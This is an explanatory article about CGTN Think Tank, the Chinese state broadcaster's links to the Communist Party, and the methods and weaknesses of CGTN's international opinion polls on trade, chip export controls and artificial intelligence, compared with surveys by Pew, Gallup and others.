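# CGTN Think Tank and its global opinion polls on AI and technology rivalry

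## The broadcaster and its think tank

CGTN Think Tank is the research and discussion body of China Global Television Network (CGTN), the international, multi-language service of China's state broadcaster. CGTN launched it in December 2019. CGTN also publishes polls of foreign opinion, some under the think tank's name and many under its own, on Covid-19, trade, artificial intelligence and American limits on computer chip sales to China. It sends out the results as press releases, which other sites reprint, so they also reach people who never watch Chinese television. CGTN's *78.34% of people believe China vitalized world economy* (2022) begins with what "people from around the world" believe, referring to respondents from a list of developed and developing countries, whose average age was 38.64. The text went out through the release service PR Newswire and appeared unchanged on the site of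 the Australian Associated Press. Three years later, the finance page of a local American newspaper carried CGTN's *Why Confidence in China Is Becoming an International Consensus* (2025). Readers there see a percentage, the word "global" and a familiar masthead, and have to work out for themselves who ran the poll and who answered it.

### Under the Publicity Department

China Central Television (CCTV), the state television network, launched CGTN on 31 December 2016 as a new brand for its foreign-language channels. Lingua Sinica's short profile, *China Global Television Network (CGTN)*, lists services in English, Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian and an audience in more than 160 countries and regions. The network is based in Beijing and has production centres in Nairobi, Washington and London. According to CGTN's *About Us*, it aims to provide accurate and timely news and to improve understanding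 and trust between China and other countries.

In 2018 the Communist Party merged CCTV with two national radio services to form China Media Group, which also took in CGTN. The group is formally under the State Council, China's cabinet, but in practice it answers to the Party's Publicity Department, whose Chinese name still means "Propaganda Department" although the English translation has changed. *Ownership and control of Chinese media* (2021) documents this structure. Its publisher, Safeguard Defenders, is a human-rights group critical of Beijing, but the report relies mostly on official texts, including two of CGTN's own news reports on the merger. Under the Party's reform plan, the merged broadcaster is to spread the Party's theories, political line and policies, build up its international reach, and tell "China's story well". Xi Jinping, China's leader, had given CGTN that last instruction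 at its founding.

The chain of command is short, because Shen Haixiong is both president of China Media Group and a deputy head of the Publicity Department. He still held both posts in June 2024, according to Renmin University of China's *CMG Institute Inaugurated in Beijing* (2024). The organisation that measures foreign opinion of China reports to the department in charge of the Party's message. Safeguard Defenders concludes that "Party media" would be a more exact term than "state media".

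Foreign authorities have acted on this structure. British law requires a broadcasting licensee to control what its channel shows, and it bars political bodies from controlling licensees. Ofcom, the British regulator, withdrew CGTN's licence on 4 February 2021 because, according to its *Decision* (2021), the licence holder, Star China Media Limited, had no editorial responsibility for CGTN's output. Ofcom also refused to transfer the licence to a CGTN company because CGTN was "ultimately controlled by the Chinese Communist Party", as quoted in DW's *UK revokes license of China's CGTN broadcaster* (2021). Neither reason concerned the accuracy of CGTN's programmes.

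A month later, Ofcom imposed two fines over programme content. One *Notice of Sanction* (2021) imposed £125,000 for serious breaches of Ofcom's impartiality rules in five programmes broadcast from August to November 2019, during the Hong Kong protests. A second *Notice of Sanction* (2021) added £100,000 for unfairness and invasion of privacy in two broadcasts from 2013 and 2014, before the channel took the name CGTN. The French authorities later allowed CGTN to broadcast from France.

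The United States required CGTN to disclose its foreign ties rather than banning it. CGTN America, the Washington bureau, registered on 1 February 2019 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires those who work for foreign governments to declare it. Capeloto (2019), in *Chinese State-Run Media Company Registers Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act*, cites press reports that the Justice Department had ordered the registration in September 2018. A year after the registration, the U.S. Department of State's *Determination Pursuant to the Foreign Missions Act* (2020) put the American offices of CGTN and four other Chinese media organisations in a legal category that also covers embassies. The bureau still operates, through a company called MediaLinks TV, and still files its accounts. MediaLinks TV's *Supplemental Statement* (2026) lists CCTV as the foreign principal, meaning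 the client, and describes CGTN as a division of CCTV.

### From a borrowed think tank to its own

Before CGTN had its own think tank, it worked with the Center for China and Globalization, signing an agreement about a year after the broadcaster's launch. In *CGTN signs cooperative deal with CCG to strengthen global outreach*, Meng reports that Jiang Heping, CGTN's managing director, wanted stronger commentary for his channels. CGTN calls the Center China's leading independent think tank, but Meng quotes its chairman, Long Yongtu, a former vice minister of commerce, describing think tanks as carriers of "national soft power". After the signing, the Center presented ten suggestions for trade between China and the United States, including an end to "excessive export limits" on American high-tech goods. The same complaint, raised here at CGTN's first think-tank event, was central to the later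 polls on chips.

CGTN launched its think tank in Beijing on 4 December 2019, at the third CGTN Global Media Summit. *CGTN global media summit overview* (Wu) reports that about 300 guests from media companies, technology firms and think tanks attended, and that 27 think-tank leaders witnessed the launch. Shen Haixiong told the guests that global media should be "constructive, not destructive". *CGTN launches think tank in Beijing* (Du, 2019), published in the state newspaper China Daily, gives the same account, but the two articles share whole sentences and so amount to one source.

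The stated aim was to create an open platform where Chinese and foreign think tanks would exchange views. *CGTN Think Tank* (Summer, 2019), an opinion piece on CGTN's site, adds that CGTN would bring foreign experts to China and send Chinese experts abroad. It would also assemble a team of commentators to supply "intellectual and data support for content creation". This phrase is the closest the launch coverage comes to mentioning polling, and it presents the think tank's work as support for the broadcaster's programmes. Summer expected the think tank to make CGTN more competitive in the international media market.

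Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, sent a video message for the launch, as did four former prime ministers: Romano Prodi of Italy, Esko Aho of Finland, Jenny Shipley of New Zealand and Han Seung-soo of South Korea. Yves Leterme, a former prime minister of Belgium, welcomed the think tank on behalf of "we, as Europeans". Nothing in the coverage suggests that any of the six took a post there, and their greetings predate the polls. Summer also says that some 50 international think tanks had signed up as partners, but does not list them.

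In a long study of Chinese influence for the French defence ministry's research institute, Charon and Jeangène Vilmer (2021) found that the think tank had made little public about its partnerships or activities, so its influence was hard to judge but appeared modest. They did find that it had held debates, including one on traditional Chinese medicine as a treatment for Covid-19 and others promoting the idea that the virus might not have come from China. They concluded that the think tank was more a networking tool than a producer of ideas. The study predates most of the polls, so it doesn't show how much research the think tank has done since.

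CGTN does not name the think tank's director or researchers, or give its budget, in its reports on the launch and the polls. The closest thing to a published account is the one MediaLinks TV files in Washington, which shows that it received $26.1 million from CCTV and spent $31.3 million in the six months to the end of February 2026. That money funded a news bureau, and in describing its work for the period the company mentions news programmes, a concert, an art exhibition and many Spring Festival videos, but not the think tank or any poll.

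Research on other Chinese think tanks suggests, by analogy, how CGTN Think Tank might operate. For *The media and think tanks in China*, Zhang (2021) spent six months observing one prominent institute and interviewed two of its staff. Zhang found that the institute had semi-official standing and acted largely as an advocate for the government. One institute and two interviews are limited evidence, and CGTN Think Tank is less independent to begin with because it belongs outright to a Party-led broadcaster.

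China Media Group, CGTN's parent, has since set up a second think tank, the CMG Institute, which is separate from CGTN Think Tank. The institute opened on 7 June 2024 to do policy research on "major national strategic needs", as Renmin University of China reported, and its first projects included one with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the development and governance of AI. The university's report doesn't connect the institute with CGTN's polls.

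### Who signs the polls

The name on the polls has changed over the years. In August 2022, CGTN's *Only 6% believe U.S. will continue to dominate the world* (2022) credited a survey in 22 countries to CGTN Think Tank and the Chinese Institute of Public Opinion at Renmin University, a state university in Beijing. Huanqiu's Chinese-language report on the poll, *全球民调仅6.31%受访者认为美国将继续主宰世界*, also names the think tank and places it within China Media Group. The same two bodies were credited with a poll of 3,500 people on science and technology in late 2022, which CGTN published with a long passage on American chip policy. They were credited again in January 2023, in CGTN's *China shouldering responsibility in global COVID-19 fight* (2023).

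After that, CGTN stopped naming the think tank in its polls. CGTN (2024) credited a June 2024 poll of Asian views of the United States to "CGTN and Renmin University of China". In May 2025, CGTN's *Over half of global respondents say they benefit more from trade* (2025) listed CGTN alone as the pollster, with 31,004 respondents. In October 2025, CGTN again named only itself for a three-year survey of 59,000 people in 46 countries. CGTN is also the only name on the 2026 polls on AI and technology rivalry.

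CGTN was never careful about how it labelled its polls, so the absence of the think tank's name does not show that it has stopped polling. Headlines said "CGTN poll" even when the text below named the think tank. CGTN's late-2022 report on science and technology mentions "a CGTN survey" of young people from that October and names no partner. This looks like the survey of 4,700 people under 30 that Cerny's *Public Opinion Propaganda* lists among the joint polls with Renmin. If so, CGTN was already using its name alone for joint work. The same may be true of the three-year survey, since its data should go back to a time when CGTN was still naming partners.

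The best clue to who now conducts the polls comes from Renmin University of China. Its *Flagship Cultural Brands* (2026) describes a Global Opinion Research Center that has designed and carried out more than 60 international surveys since June 2022, works with media organisations, and employs former staff of CCTV's English channels. The dates fit CGTN's polls well, but the description names neither CGTN nor its think tank as a client, so the center's role in the polls remains a guess.

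Polls signed "CGTN Think Tank" belong to the think tank. Those signed "CGTN" belong to CGTN, and the think tank's part in them is unknown. Both have the same owner, so neither signature makes a result more independent. What CGTN discloses about the sample in one poll can't be assumed to apply to a poll with a different signature.

### Terms used for the polls

US chip export controls forbid sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require licences for them. Some controls apply to the product and others to the buyer. CGTN's late-2022 report explained that once Washington puts a Chinese company on its "entity list", American suppliers need a special licence to ship it even low-tech goods.

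In a random sample, researchers choose people by chance from the whole population they want to describe, so everyone in it has a known chance of selection. For a panel survey, a polling company recruits people in advance to answer questionnaires, then picks among them to match, for example, national figures for age and sex. In an open web vote, anyone who comes across the question online can answer, and no one selects a sample.

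The margin of error is how far a random sample's result is likely to differ by chance from the result for the whole population. For a yes-or-no question on which people split about evenly, the usual margin in percentage points is 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. A random sample of 3,500 people would have a margin of about 1.7 points, and one of 31,004 about 0.6. The formula does not measure the error in a poll that didn't choose its respondents at random.

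That is because of self-selection, the distortion that arises when people choose whether to take part. Suppose 30 percent of a country approves of some policy, and those who approve are four times as likely as the rest to click on a poll about it. The poll will show about 63 percent approval, however many people vote. Cerny quotes research finding that an unmethodical survey of 250,000 people could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten, which has a margin of error of about 31 points.

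The wording of a leading question pushes respondents towards a particular answer, and even a well-drawn sample doesn't correct for this. CGTN reported that 82.1 percent of respondents in the late-2022 poll opposed American "technological bullying". Few people would say they support bullying, so a question that used this phrase would be leading. But CGTN's report doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, so the phrase may have come from the journalist who wrote up the results rather than from the question.

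## How the polls are conducted

CGTN collects answers through open web votes and panel surveys. The questionnaires for the open votes are easier to find because CGTN runs these votes on its own website and has left several ballots online. Its 2024 ballot on American trade policy asks whether the United States is "abusing the concept of national security to practice unilateralism and bullying". CGTN has therefore used the word "bullying" in at least one question, whether or not it did so in the late-2022 poll.

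### The open web vote

CGTN begins a poll by inviting readers to vote, and in two cases the invitation gave CGTN's account of the dispute before readers reached the first question. On 2 February 2024, CGTN's *Questionnaire on U.S. lawmakers grilling TikTok CEO* (2024) described how an American senator had repeatedly asked Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's Singaporean chief executive, whether he was Chinese. It then asked readers to "take this poll". A day later CGTN reported that more than 17,000 people had voted within 24 hours, and that 76.6 percent of them thought the American action lacked legitimacy. In October 2025, CGTN's *Poll on new round of China-U.S. tariff confrontation* (2025) mentioned new American "restrictive measures" and China's "necessary countermeasures" before asking for opinions.

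CGTN posts these polls on its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms. Its poll on China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 has eight questions, none of them about the voter's age, sex or country. The poll's built-in messages include "You have already voted. Please do not vote again", and an older CGTN poll on climate change has a similar line, so CGTN makes some attempt to stop repeat voting. It doesn't explain how it recognises a returning voter. If it relies on a browser cookie, someone could vote again from a second device.

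CGTN held some earlier votes on social media. In July 2021 CGTN (2021) published a think-tank poll, run on Twitter and Facebook, about whether politics had distorted the search for the origins of Covid-19. Among Twitter voters, 90 percent of Spanish speakers agreed that it had, compared with 68 percent of Arabic speakers, so the overall result depends heavily on how many people voted in each language. CGTN's later reports usually give one total for all five languages and no weights. In February 2025, however, CGTN (2025) reported an open vote of 6,603 people alongside separate percentages for "Mexican respondents". Either CGTN had some way of telling where voters lived, or it mixed in figures from another survey.

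CGTN's questions are easiest to compare with its published results in a poll on relations between China and the United States. The six questions match the six results in CGTN's *Nearly 80% say good China-U.S. relations critical to global governance* (2023), published that July. The third question combined the claim that the relationship is not a zero-sum game with the claim that any attempt to "transform and contain the other side is unrealistic". CGTN reported 83.7 percent agreement with the first claim and left out the second. The fifth question said the key was to carry out what the two presidents had agreed at their 2022 meeting in Bali. In July CGTN described the 81.9 percent who agreed as favouring rational dialogue and practical action, without mentioning Bali. When CGTN asked again in November, 86 percent agreed, and CGTN opened its report with the Bali agreement.

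The July 2023 results also show that open votes can be unstable. Support for basing the relationship on mutual respect for each other's core interests was 28.5 points higher than five months earlier, while support for the statement about global governance had risen by only 2.6 points. Nearly 60,000 people voted, and the sampling error for a random sample of that size would be about 0.4 points. Different kinds of people may have voted this time, or CGTN may have changed the wording.

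Many of the ballots use leading questions. Most of the questions on American trade policy begin with an accusation against the US, such as its 76 refusals to let the World Trade Organization begin choosing appeal judges, and then ask whether the voter agrees with the conclusion. A CGTN ballot on industrial overcapacity (production beyond what markets can absorb) tells voters that American companies make 48 percent of the world's chip sales, then asks whether the American complaint about other countries is "tenable". All eleven questions in CGTN's 2026 ballot on a Chinese consumer fair favour China. The climate ballot is fairer in one respect, since one of its ten questions presents the opposing view that people shouldn't exaggerate their effect on the climate.

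The larger problem is who answers the polls. Cerny argued that CGTN's respondents probably came from its own sites and social media followers. Cerny and Singer's *3 Reasons to Ignore that Twitter (or Weibo) Poll* argues more generally that a social media poll is biased from the start by the pool of people it can reach. In the University of Illinois' *Rather than measuring information, social media polls are indicators of public engagement* (2024), a researcher explains that people can also buy large numbers of votes in social media polls from networks of fake accounts, though this is not evidence that anyone has done so in CGTN's polls.

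Self-selection can distort a poll's results even if nobody cheats. CGTN's July 2026 vote on chips and AI had 4,717 participants, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But nobody outside CGTN knows how likely supporters were to vote compared with opponents. If world opinion were evenly split and supporters were nine times as likely to vote, the poll would show 90 percent support, an error of 40 points.

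Turnout has been lower in the more recent votes. CGTN counted nearly 60,000 in July 2023 and 17,000 in February 2024, but 6,572 in October 2025, 9,618 in May 2026 and 7,438 in a June 2026 vote on AI in the media.

Open votes don't always produce the most flattering number, though. In October 2025, CGTN's *Global respondents believe U.S. suffers more in tariff war* reported that 87 percent agreed that trade between the two countries is fundamentally mutually beneficial. In May 2026, CGTN reported 68.2 percent agreement with nearly the same claim in an open vote, three days after a panel survey had found 74.6 percent. Seven months of news may have changed some minds, but the two votes also had different respondents and slightly different wording, so the 19-point fall doesn't show that world opinion changed.

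### The panel surveys with Renmin University

That panel survey came out just before Donald Trump's state visit to China in May 2026. CGTN and Renmin University surveyed 12,302 people aged 18 to 65 in 39 countries through an online panel, and designed the sample to match each country's census by age and sex. CGTN reported agreement with five statements, ranging from 67.9 percent for the view that both countries can gain and that their trade frictions are "not irreconcilable" to 78.6 percent for more dialogue based on mutual respect.

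CGTN also gave separate figures for developing countries and for the United States. Both were 72.8 percent on the trade-frictions statement, well above the world figure. The other developed countries together must therefore have been below 67.9 percent, but CGTN published no figure for them.

CGTN's partner at Renmin University is an institute whose name CGTN translates in several ways, including "New Era International Communication Research Institute" and "Institute of International Communication Studies in the New Era". China Media Group and the university set it up jointly, according to CGTN's *80% of global respondents show confidence in China's economy* (2025). China Media Group is CGTN's parent, so CGTN's parent co-founded the body that is supposed to give the surveys academic credibility. The 2022 polls had a different partner, which Huanqiu named in Chinese as the university's institute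 for national governance and public opinion. Cerny placed it within the School of Journalism and Communication and warned readers not to confuse it with Renmin's widely respected National Survey Research Center.

CGTN also credits Renmin and the joint institute with working on two of the larger surveys, the May 2025 survey of 31,004 people (CGTN, 2025) and the three-year survey of 59,000 (CGTN, 2025).

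CGTN doesn't name the company that runs the panel or collects the answers. Renmin University of China's *Global Opinion Survey* (2026) lists "prominent polling firms" among the partners of the university's Global Opinion Research Center but doesn't name them either. The center regularly runs an annual survey on "civilizational diversity and exchange", the same subject as a CGTN–Renmin survey in July 2025. This makes it more likely that the center works on CGTN's polls.

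### The number 12,302

CGTN's *Global respondents believe exchanges and mutual learning among civilizations inject stability* reports 12,302 respondents in 41 countries for the July 2025 survey, the same number of respondents that the May 2026 survey reports in 39 countries. A misprint in the first article is unlikely because Xu (2025), in *Diversity of civilizations drives human progress*, also gives 12,302 respondents and 41 countries, although Xu names China Media Group rather than CGTN as Renmin's partner. Renmin University of China's *Chinese Popular Culture Fosters People-to-People Connectivity* (2026) also counts 12,302 valid responses.

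CGTN has published this data set more than once. In March 2026 it presented a survey of 12,302 people in 41 countries without giving interview dates, and several of the percentages match those of July 2025 to the decimal. Reuse of the data doesn't explain why the May survey has the same total, since that survey covers two fewer countries and asks about relations between China and the United States. Dropping two countries from the older data would have lowered the total. CGTN may have put both sets of questions to the same people and counted the countries differently, or someone may have copied the number from one text into another. The match could also be chance, since the joint surveys are often about this size. The Diplomatic Insight's *Worldwide Respondents Approve China’s Role in Human Rights Governance, CGTN Poll Finds* reports 12,000 people in 43 countries for another one in June 2026.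 But identical totals are much less likely to occur by chance than similar ones. The interview dates and the number of respondents in each country would probably settle the matter, but CGTN has published neither.

The poll had 12,302 respondents in 39 countries, or about 315 per country on average. If those were random samples, each national result would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The difference between the American figure for the importance of stable relations, 76.7 percent, and the world figure of 75 percent would fall within that margin. The American sample may have been larger than 315, but CGTN doesn't give its size.

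CGTN does not explain how it combines countries into a "global" percentage. If it pools equal national samples, Singapore counts for as much as India. The choice of countries then affects the result, because opinions differ by region. In the July 2025 article on China's economy, 78 percent of all respondents thought their country benefited from trade with China, compared with 90.6 percent of respondents in Africa. Including more African countries would then raise the global figure.

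### Statements that are hard to reject

The trade item in the May 2026 survey shows why high agreement can mean little. Respondents supposedly endorsed the view that the essence of trade between China and the United States is mutual benefit, that cooperation helps both sides and that confrontation harms both. Someone who thinks China gets most of the benefit, but that a trade war would hurt everyone, can't accurately agree or disagree. If that person agrees, CGTN counts them among the 74.6 percent who see the trade as mutually beneficial. CGTN's news article on the survey included the part about mutual benefit but omitted the part about confrontation, which may have persuaded many people to agree.

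Another result also differs in the same article. In CGTN's list of findings, 78.6 percent thought that China and the United States should strengthen dialogue. In the article, the 78.6 percent "called on the United States" to return to a rational view of the relationship. Perhaps the original question contained both ideas. Without the questionnaire, readers can't tell whether respondents criticised Washington or only favoured dialogue. The two texts also give different age ranges, 18 to 65 in one and "18 and above" in the other.

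People also tend to agree with statements put to them, particularly agreeable ones on subjects they haven't thought much about. Renmin University of China's *Global Recognition of the Concept of Mutual Learning Among Civilizations* (2026), part of the full report on the July 2025 survey, lists more than 30 statements, each of which drew between 80 and 92 percent agreement. One is that no country should impose its values on others, which a person could agree with while considering China an offender. The China Media Project similarly objected that a survey by Global Times, another state outlet, had "introduced" Chinese policies to respondents before asking about them. CGTN's panel articles don't show whether its respondents got similar introductions.

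Percentages are lower when respondents have to choose between options than when they are asked whether they agree with a statement. In the survey of 31,004 people, 35.8 percent preferred cooperation with China, 27.4 percent preferred the United States, and more than a third picked neither. According to Renmin University of China's *Overall Perception of Chinese Culture and Global Influence* (2026), 64.3 percent of respondents to the July 2025 survey on civilizations agreed that Chinese culture is open to the outside world and eager to learn from others. When asked which features characterise it, only 26.1 percent chose "inclusiveness". Innovation was the top choice at 60.6 percent, and 45.8 percent chose continuity, so respondents must have been able to name more than one feature. CGTN's article nevertheless reported that they regarded innovation as "the most important feature".

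### What a panel does better

Even so, the panel surveys are a clear improvement on the open votes. A polling panel can reach people who have never visited CGTN's website, and matching by age and sex keeps a sample from being mostly young men, for example. Cerny suspected that CGTN found its respondents among its own followers, which was reasonable for the earlier polls but doesn't fit the method CGTN now describes.

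The panels also produce results that an open vote on CGTN's site probably would not. In August 2025, CGTN (2025) reported that only 46.5 percent of respondents saw the rise of emerging powers as good for the post-war international order, though it added that this was the majority view in 26 countries. In Renmin's report, 47.2 percent of respondents did not feel they understood Chinese culture, a figure CGTN left out of its own article.

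An online panel misses people without internet access and people who would never sign up to answer surveys. An upper age limit of 65 also excludes many retired people. Matching by age and sex does not correct for differences in education or income. CGTN's *China's economy becomes the world's economic engine* (2022) reports that 54.71 percent of respondents to the August 2022 poll had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the share among adults in India or South Africa, two of the countries covered.

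A poll's results can depend heavily on its respondents' incomes. In March 2026, CGTN and Renmin surveyed 2,001 Americans aged 18 to 65, matched by age and sex. Overall, 60.6 percent were optimistic about relations with China, compared with 85.9 percent of high earners. If the panel had too many high earners, the national figure would be too high, and matching by age and sex wouldn't correct it.

The same survey found that 83.1 percent of Americans thought good ties with China were highly important. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs had asked Americans in July 2025 which policy they preferred, and 53 percent chose friendly cooperation and engagement. Zhong (2025) welcomed that figure in *Insights from 2025 China-US economic and trade ties*, published in the Party newspaper People's Daily. The two results are compatible, since a person can value good ties and still want Washington to limit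 China's power, but the Council's question is a better measure of what Americans want their government to do.

### Disclosure

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for pollsters, asks in its code for disclosure of a survey's sponsor, who conducted it, the exact questions, how respondents were found, the interview dates, the sample size and the weighting. Large research organisations routinely publish most of this. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for its 2025 global survey names the three organisations that directed the interviews by telephone, face to face and online. Pew Research Center (2026) also published a questionnaire on AI, including the instruction to vary the order of the answers, which guards against people favouring the first one.

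Even an advocacy group can meet much of the standard. The AI Policy Institute, one such group in the United States, polled voters on chip controls in June 2026. Its *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* gives the date, the weighting and a margin of error of 3.9 points for a sample of 1,023. The formula for a simple random sample would give 3.1 points, and the larger figure probably allows for the weighting. The questions may also be slanted, but AI Policy Institute (2026) printed them with the results, so readers can judge.

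| | CGTN open votes | CGTN–Renmin survey, May 2026 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected the answers | CGTN, on its own site | Joint institute; no fieldwork company named | AI Policy Institute |
| Interview dates | A 24-hour period | None | 18 June 2026 |
| Exact questions | On the ballot pages | None | Yes |
| Weighting | None | Sample matched by age and sex; no weights given | Gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote |
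| Separate results | Rarely | Developing countries and the United States | By party and other groups |

CGTN's open votes do better than its panel survey on the exact questions, although readers have to find the ballot page for themselves.

Pollsters who work in many countries also need to know whether people understand a question in the same way. Before asking about AI around the world, Gallup tested several definitions and found that an abstract one confused people, and that some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for all AI. Gallup chose a definition based on common uses, with examples of tools suited to each country. Renmin's center advertises using generative AI to write questionnaires quickly, but neither it nor CGTN has described similar testing for the joint surveys.

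## Polls on public attitudes to AI

CGTN published at least four polls on AI between March and July 2026, not counting its 30 July vote on American restrictions. All four came out around official events in China: one around a technology forum in Beijing, one around China Media Group's own forum, and two just before and just after the World AI Conference in Shanghai. An earlier survey by Renmin University is a useful starting point because it included a question about jobs.

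### Renmin's digital technology survey, 2025

Renmin's Global Opinion Research Center, which may also work on CGTN's panel surveys, questioned 7,599 people from an online sample pool in 38 countries in 2025, an average of 200 per country. China Daily led its report with the finding that 86 percent praised China's advances in digital technology. Approval was 94.3 percent in Africa, 93 percent in South America, 91.1 percent in Southeast Asia, 90.7 percent in South and Central Asia and 88.1 percent in the Middle East. These are all above the world figure, so the regions the article omits, presumably including Europe and North America, must have been below it.

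The respondents were less sure about AI itself. While 62.7 percent thought it had a positive effect on efficiency at work and 64.9 percent saw benefits for students' learning, only 34.9 percent were optimistic about its effect on employment. Some of the other 65.1 percent may have expected no change rather than harm. The same people answered the questions about efficiency and employment, so the gap of nearly 28 points between the two results is probably more reliable than either percentage alone.

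### The Zhongguancun vote, March 2026

The Zhongguancun Forum is a state-backed science and technology meeting in Beijing that dates from 2007. For the 2026 forum, CGTN ran an open web vote and received 8,723 responses within 24 hours. Of the eleven results it reported, ten concern either AI or China. The other was that 90.4 percent of respondents expected innovation to become the focus of competition between nations.

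| Subject | Statement, shortened | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI has more and more uses and is changing how people live | 81.7 |
| AI | A technological revolution with AI at its core has fully begun | 74.7 |
| AI | AI has a positive effect on productivity | 71.4 |
| AI | AI will be crucial for filling labour shortages as populations age | 65.6 |
| China | China can pool resources to solve key technological problems | 92.8 |
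| China | Innovation is crucial to China's shift from quantity to quality | 90.6 |
| China | The forum is a window for China to take part in global technology governance | 89.4 |
| China | China's openness in technology will create opportunities for others | 84.9 |
| China | The forum brings together scientists, entrepreneurs and investors | 84.6 |
| China | China's large population and market favour the use of innovations | 84.1 |

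Every statement about China or its forum drew more agreement than any statement about AI, with average agreement of about 88 percent for the first group and 73 percent for the second. One likely reason is self-selection, since people who vote on a Chinese broadcaster's website may like China more than they like AI. Some of the statements about China are also easy to accept. Even someone who dislikes the Chinese government can agree that a huge market helps companies put inventions to use.

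CGTN interpreted the highest figure, 92.8 percent, as highlighting "China's institutional strength". But a voter could think China is good at concentrating money on chips or robots without admiring the institutions that make this possible.

The labour question presents AI as a remedy for an ageing population and a shortage of workers, so someone who expects AI to take their job could also agree with it. It does not cover job losses, which worried Renmin's respondents. None of the eleven results concerns a risk from AI.

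### The vote on AI in the media, June 2026

The June vote, which CGTN held for the fifth forum of its parent, China Media Group, did cover risks. Of the 7,438 participants, 95.9 percent wanted media organisations to label material made with generative AI, 92 percent wanted better review of such material, and 91.1 percent wanted laws on the use of AI in the media. CGTN said the three most common worries were the authenticity of information, a faster decline in people's ability to innovate, and the misuse of personal data.

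CGTN ranked these worries but gave no percentages, so readers can't tell what share of voters worried about authenticity, or how much more common that worry was than worry about the misuse of data.

Fewer respondents agreed with the hopeful statements than with the calls for rules. 78.2 percent saw profound changes in how journalists report the news, 77.4 percent thought international cooperation between media organisations would help with the challenges of AI, and 71.7 percent expected the media to play a larger part in carrying civilisation forward and promoting cultural exchange. So CGTN doesn't simply promote AI in its polls. But the demand for labels is hard to interpret, because hardly anyone would argue that broadcasters should pass off machine-made material as human work. CGTN could have asked a harder question, such as who should enforce the labels or whether a state broadcaster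 should face the same checks as everyone else.

### Two polls around the World AI Conference

CGTN published its first poll for the World AI Conference on 15 July 2026. The conference ran from 17 to 20 July, and Xi Jinping was to speak at the opening. China Radio International (CRI), which like CGTN is part of China Media Group, carried the poll on its sites in other languages. The title of CRI's Korean article, *(CGTN 여론조사) 보편적 혜택과 선의, AI의 진정한 혜택* (2026), means roughly that benefit for all and good intentions are the true benefits of AI. CRI's Italian article, *Sondaggio CGTN* (2026), described the true benefits as inclusion and the common good. The Korean article opens with algorithmic bias (unfair treatment by automated systems) and privacy violations, and describes concern about them as a growing international issue of security, governance and fairness.

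The poll's title resembles the Party's message for the conference. On the opening day, the Party newspaper published *AI for good* (People's Daily Online, 2026), whose full title also promises "an inclusive future for all". CGTN had put this message in a headline about public opinion two days earlier.

The next poll came out on 21 July, the day after the conference ended. The question in its title, what humanity must answer when machines begin to think, probably comes from Xi. Fudan University notes that he raised four questions in his speech, and Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), which discusses the speech, opens with four questions of its own, the first of which is how people should coexist with machines that have begun to think.

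CRI introduced the poll differently in Korean and Hindi. In Korean, CRI's *CGTN 여론조사* (2026) began with the position on AI governance that China had presented in Shanghai, including the principle of putting people first. Its readers therefore learn the Chinese government's position before the public's views. In Hindi, CRI (2026) began with the history of technology and the idea that AI has begun to predict reality as well as record it.

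That official position addressed the loss of human control over AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI, quotes Xi's call at the conference to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The title of the 21 July poll comes close to this subject, but the results CGTN reported in March and June mention neither loss of control nor AI-caused catastrophes. The risks in those results and in the introduction to the 15 July poll are false information, weaker human creativity, misuse of data and bias, which are closer to everyday life.

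### Hopes and fears in other surveys

People raise loss of control over AI as a concern when polls let them. In June 2026 Public First, a London consultancy, published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media (2026), the most common fears included losing control of advanced AI, job losses, and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

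CGTN's positive picture of AI is close to some independent results. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern in Gallup's survey of 37 countries, although worry was high in the West. According to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the countries. In 25, most of those who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

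Pew's results look gloomier. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries and draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by telephone or face to face. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. In Pew's 2026 survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, a median of 37 percent were mainly concerned and 41 percent felt both equally, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

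Part of the difference between Gallup and Pew probably comes from the questions. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and that was the most common answer. Many who gave it might have chosen the positive side if they'd had to pick one. The two organisations also may not have surveyed the same 37 countries. CGTN's figure of 71.4 percent on productivity doesn't contradict either poll, since a person can believe that AI makes companies more productive and still dread its effects.

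The difference matters most on jobs. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news item on Pew's 2026 survey, reports that 76 percent of Australians and South Koreans and 71 percent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected a gain than a loss, by 27 percent to 26. In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Renmin's 34.9 percent fits this pattern much better than CGTN's question about labour shortages.

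CGTN's results are also more uniform. The 17 percentages it reported in March and June were all at least 65.6 percent, and it gave none for separate countries, so they don't show how views differ between countries. Poushter and colleagues found that the share of people mainly concerned about AI ranged from 16 percent in South Korea to 50 percent in the United States. Public First also found the most negative views in the United States, along with Canada, and the most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

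Not all of CGTN's figures are unusually high. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of Public First's respondents believed AI would transform the world. That is well above the 74.7 percent of CGTN's voters who thought an AI-driven revolution had fully begun, though some of the other voters may have expected one later.

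### Admiration for Chinese AI, and trust in it

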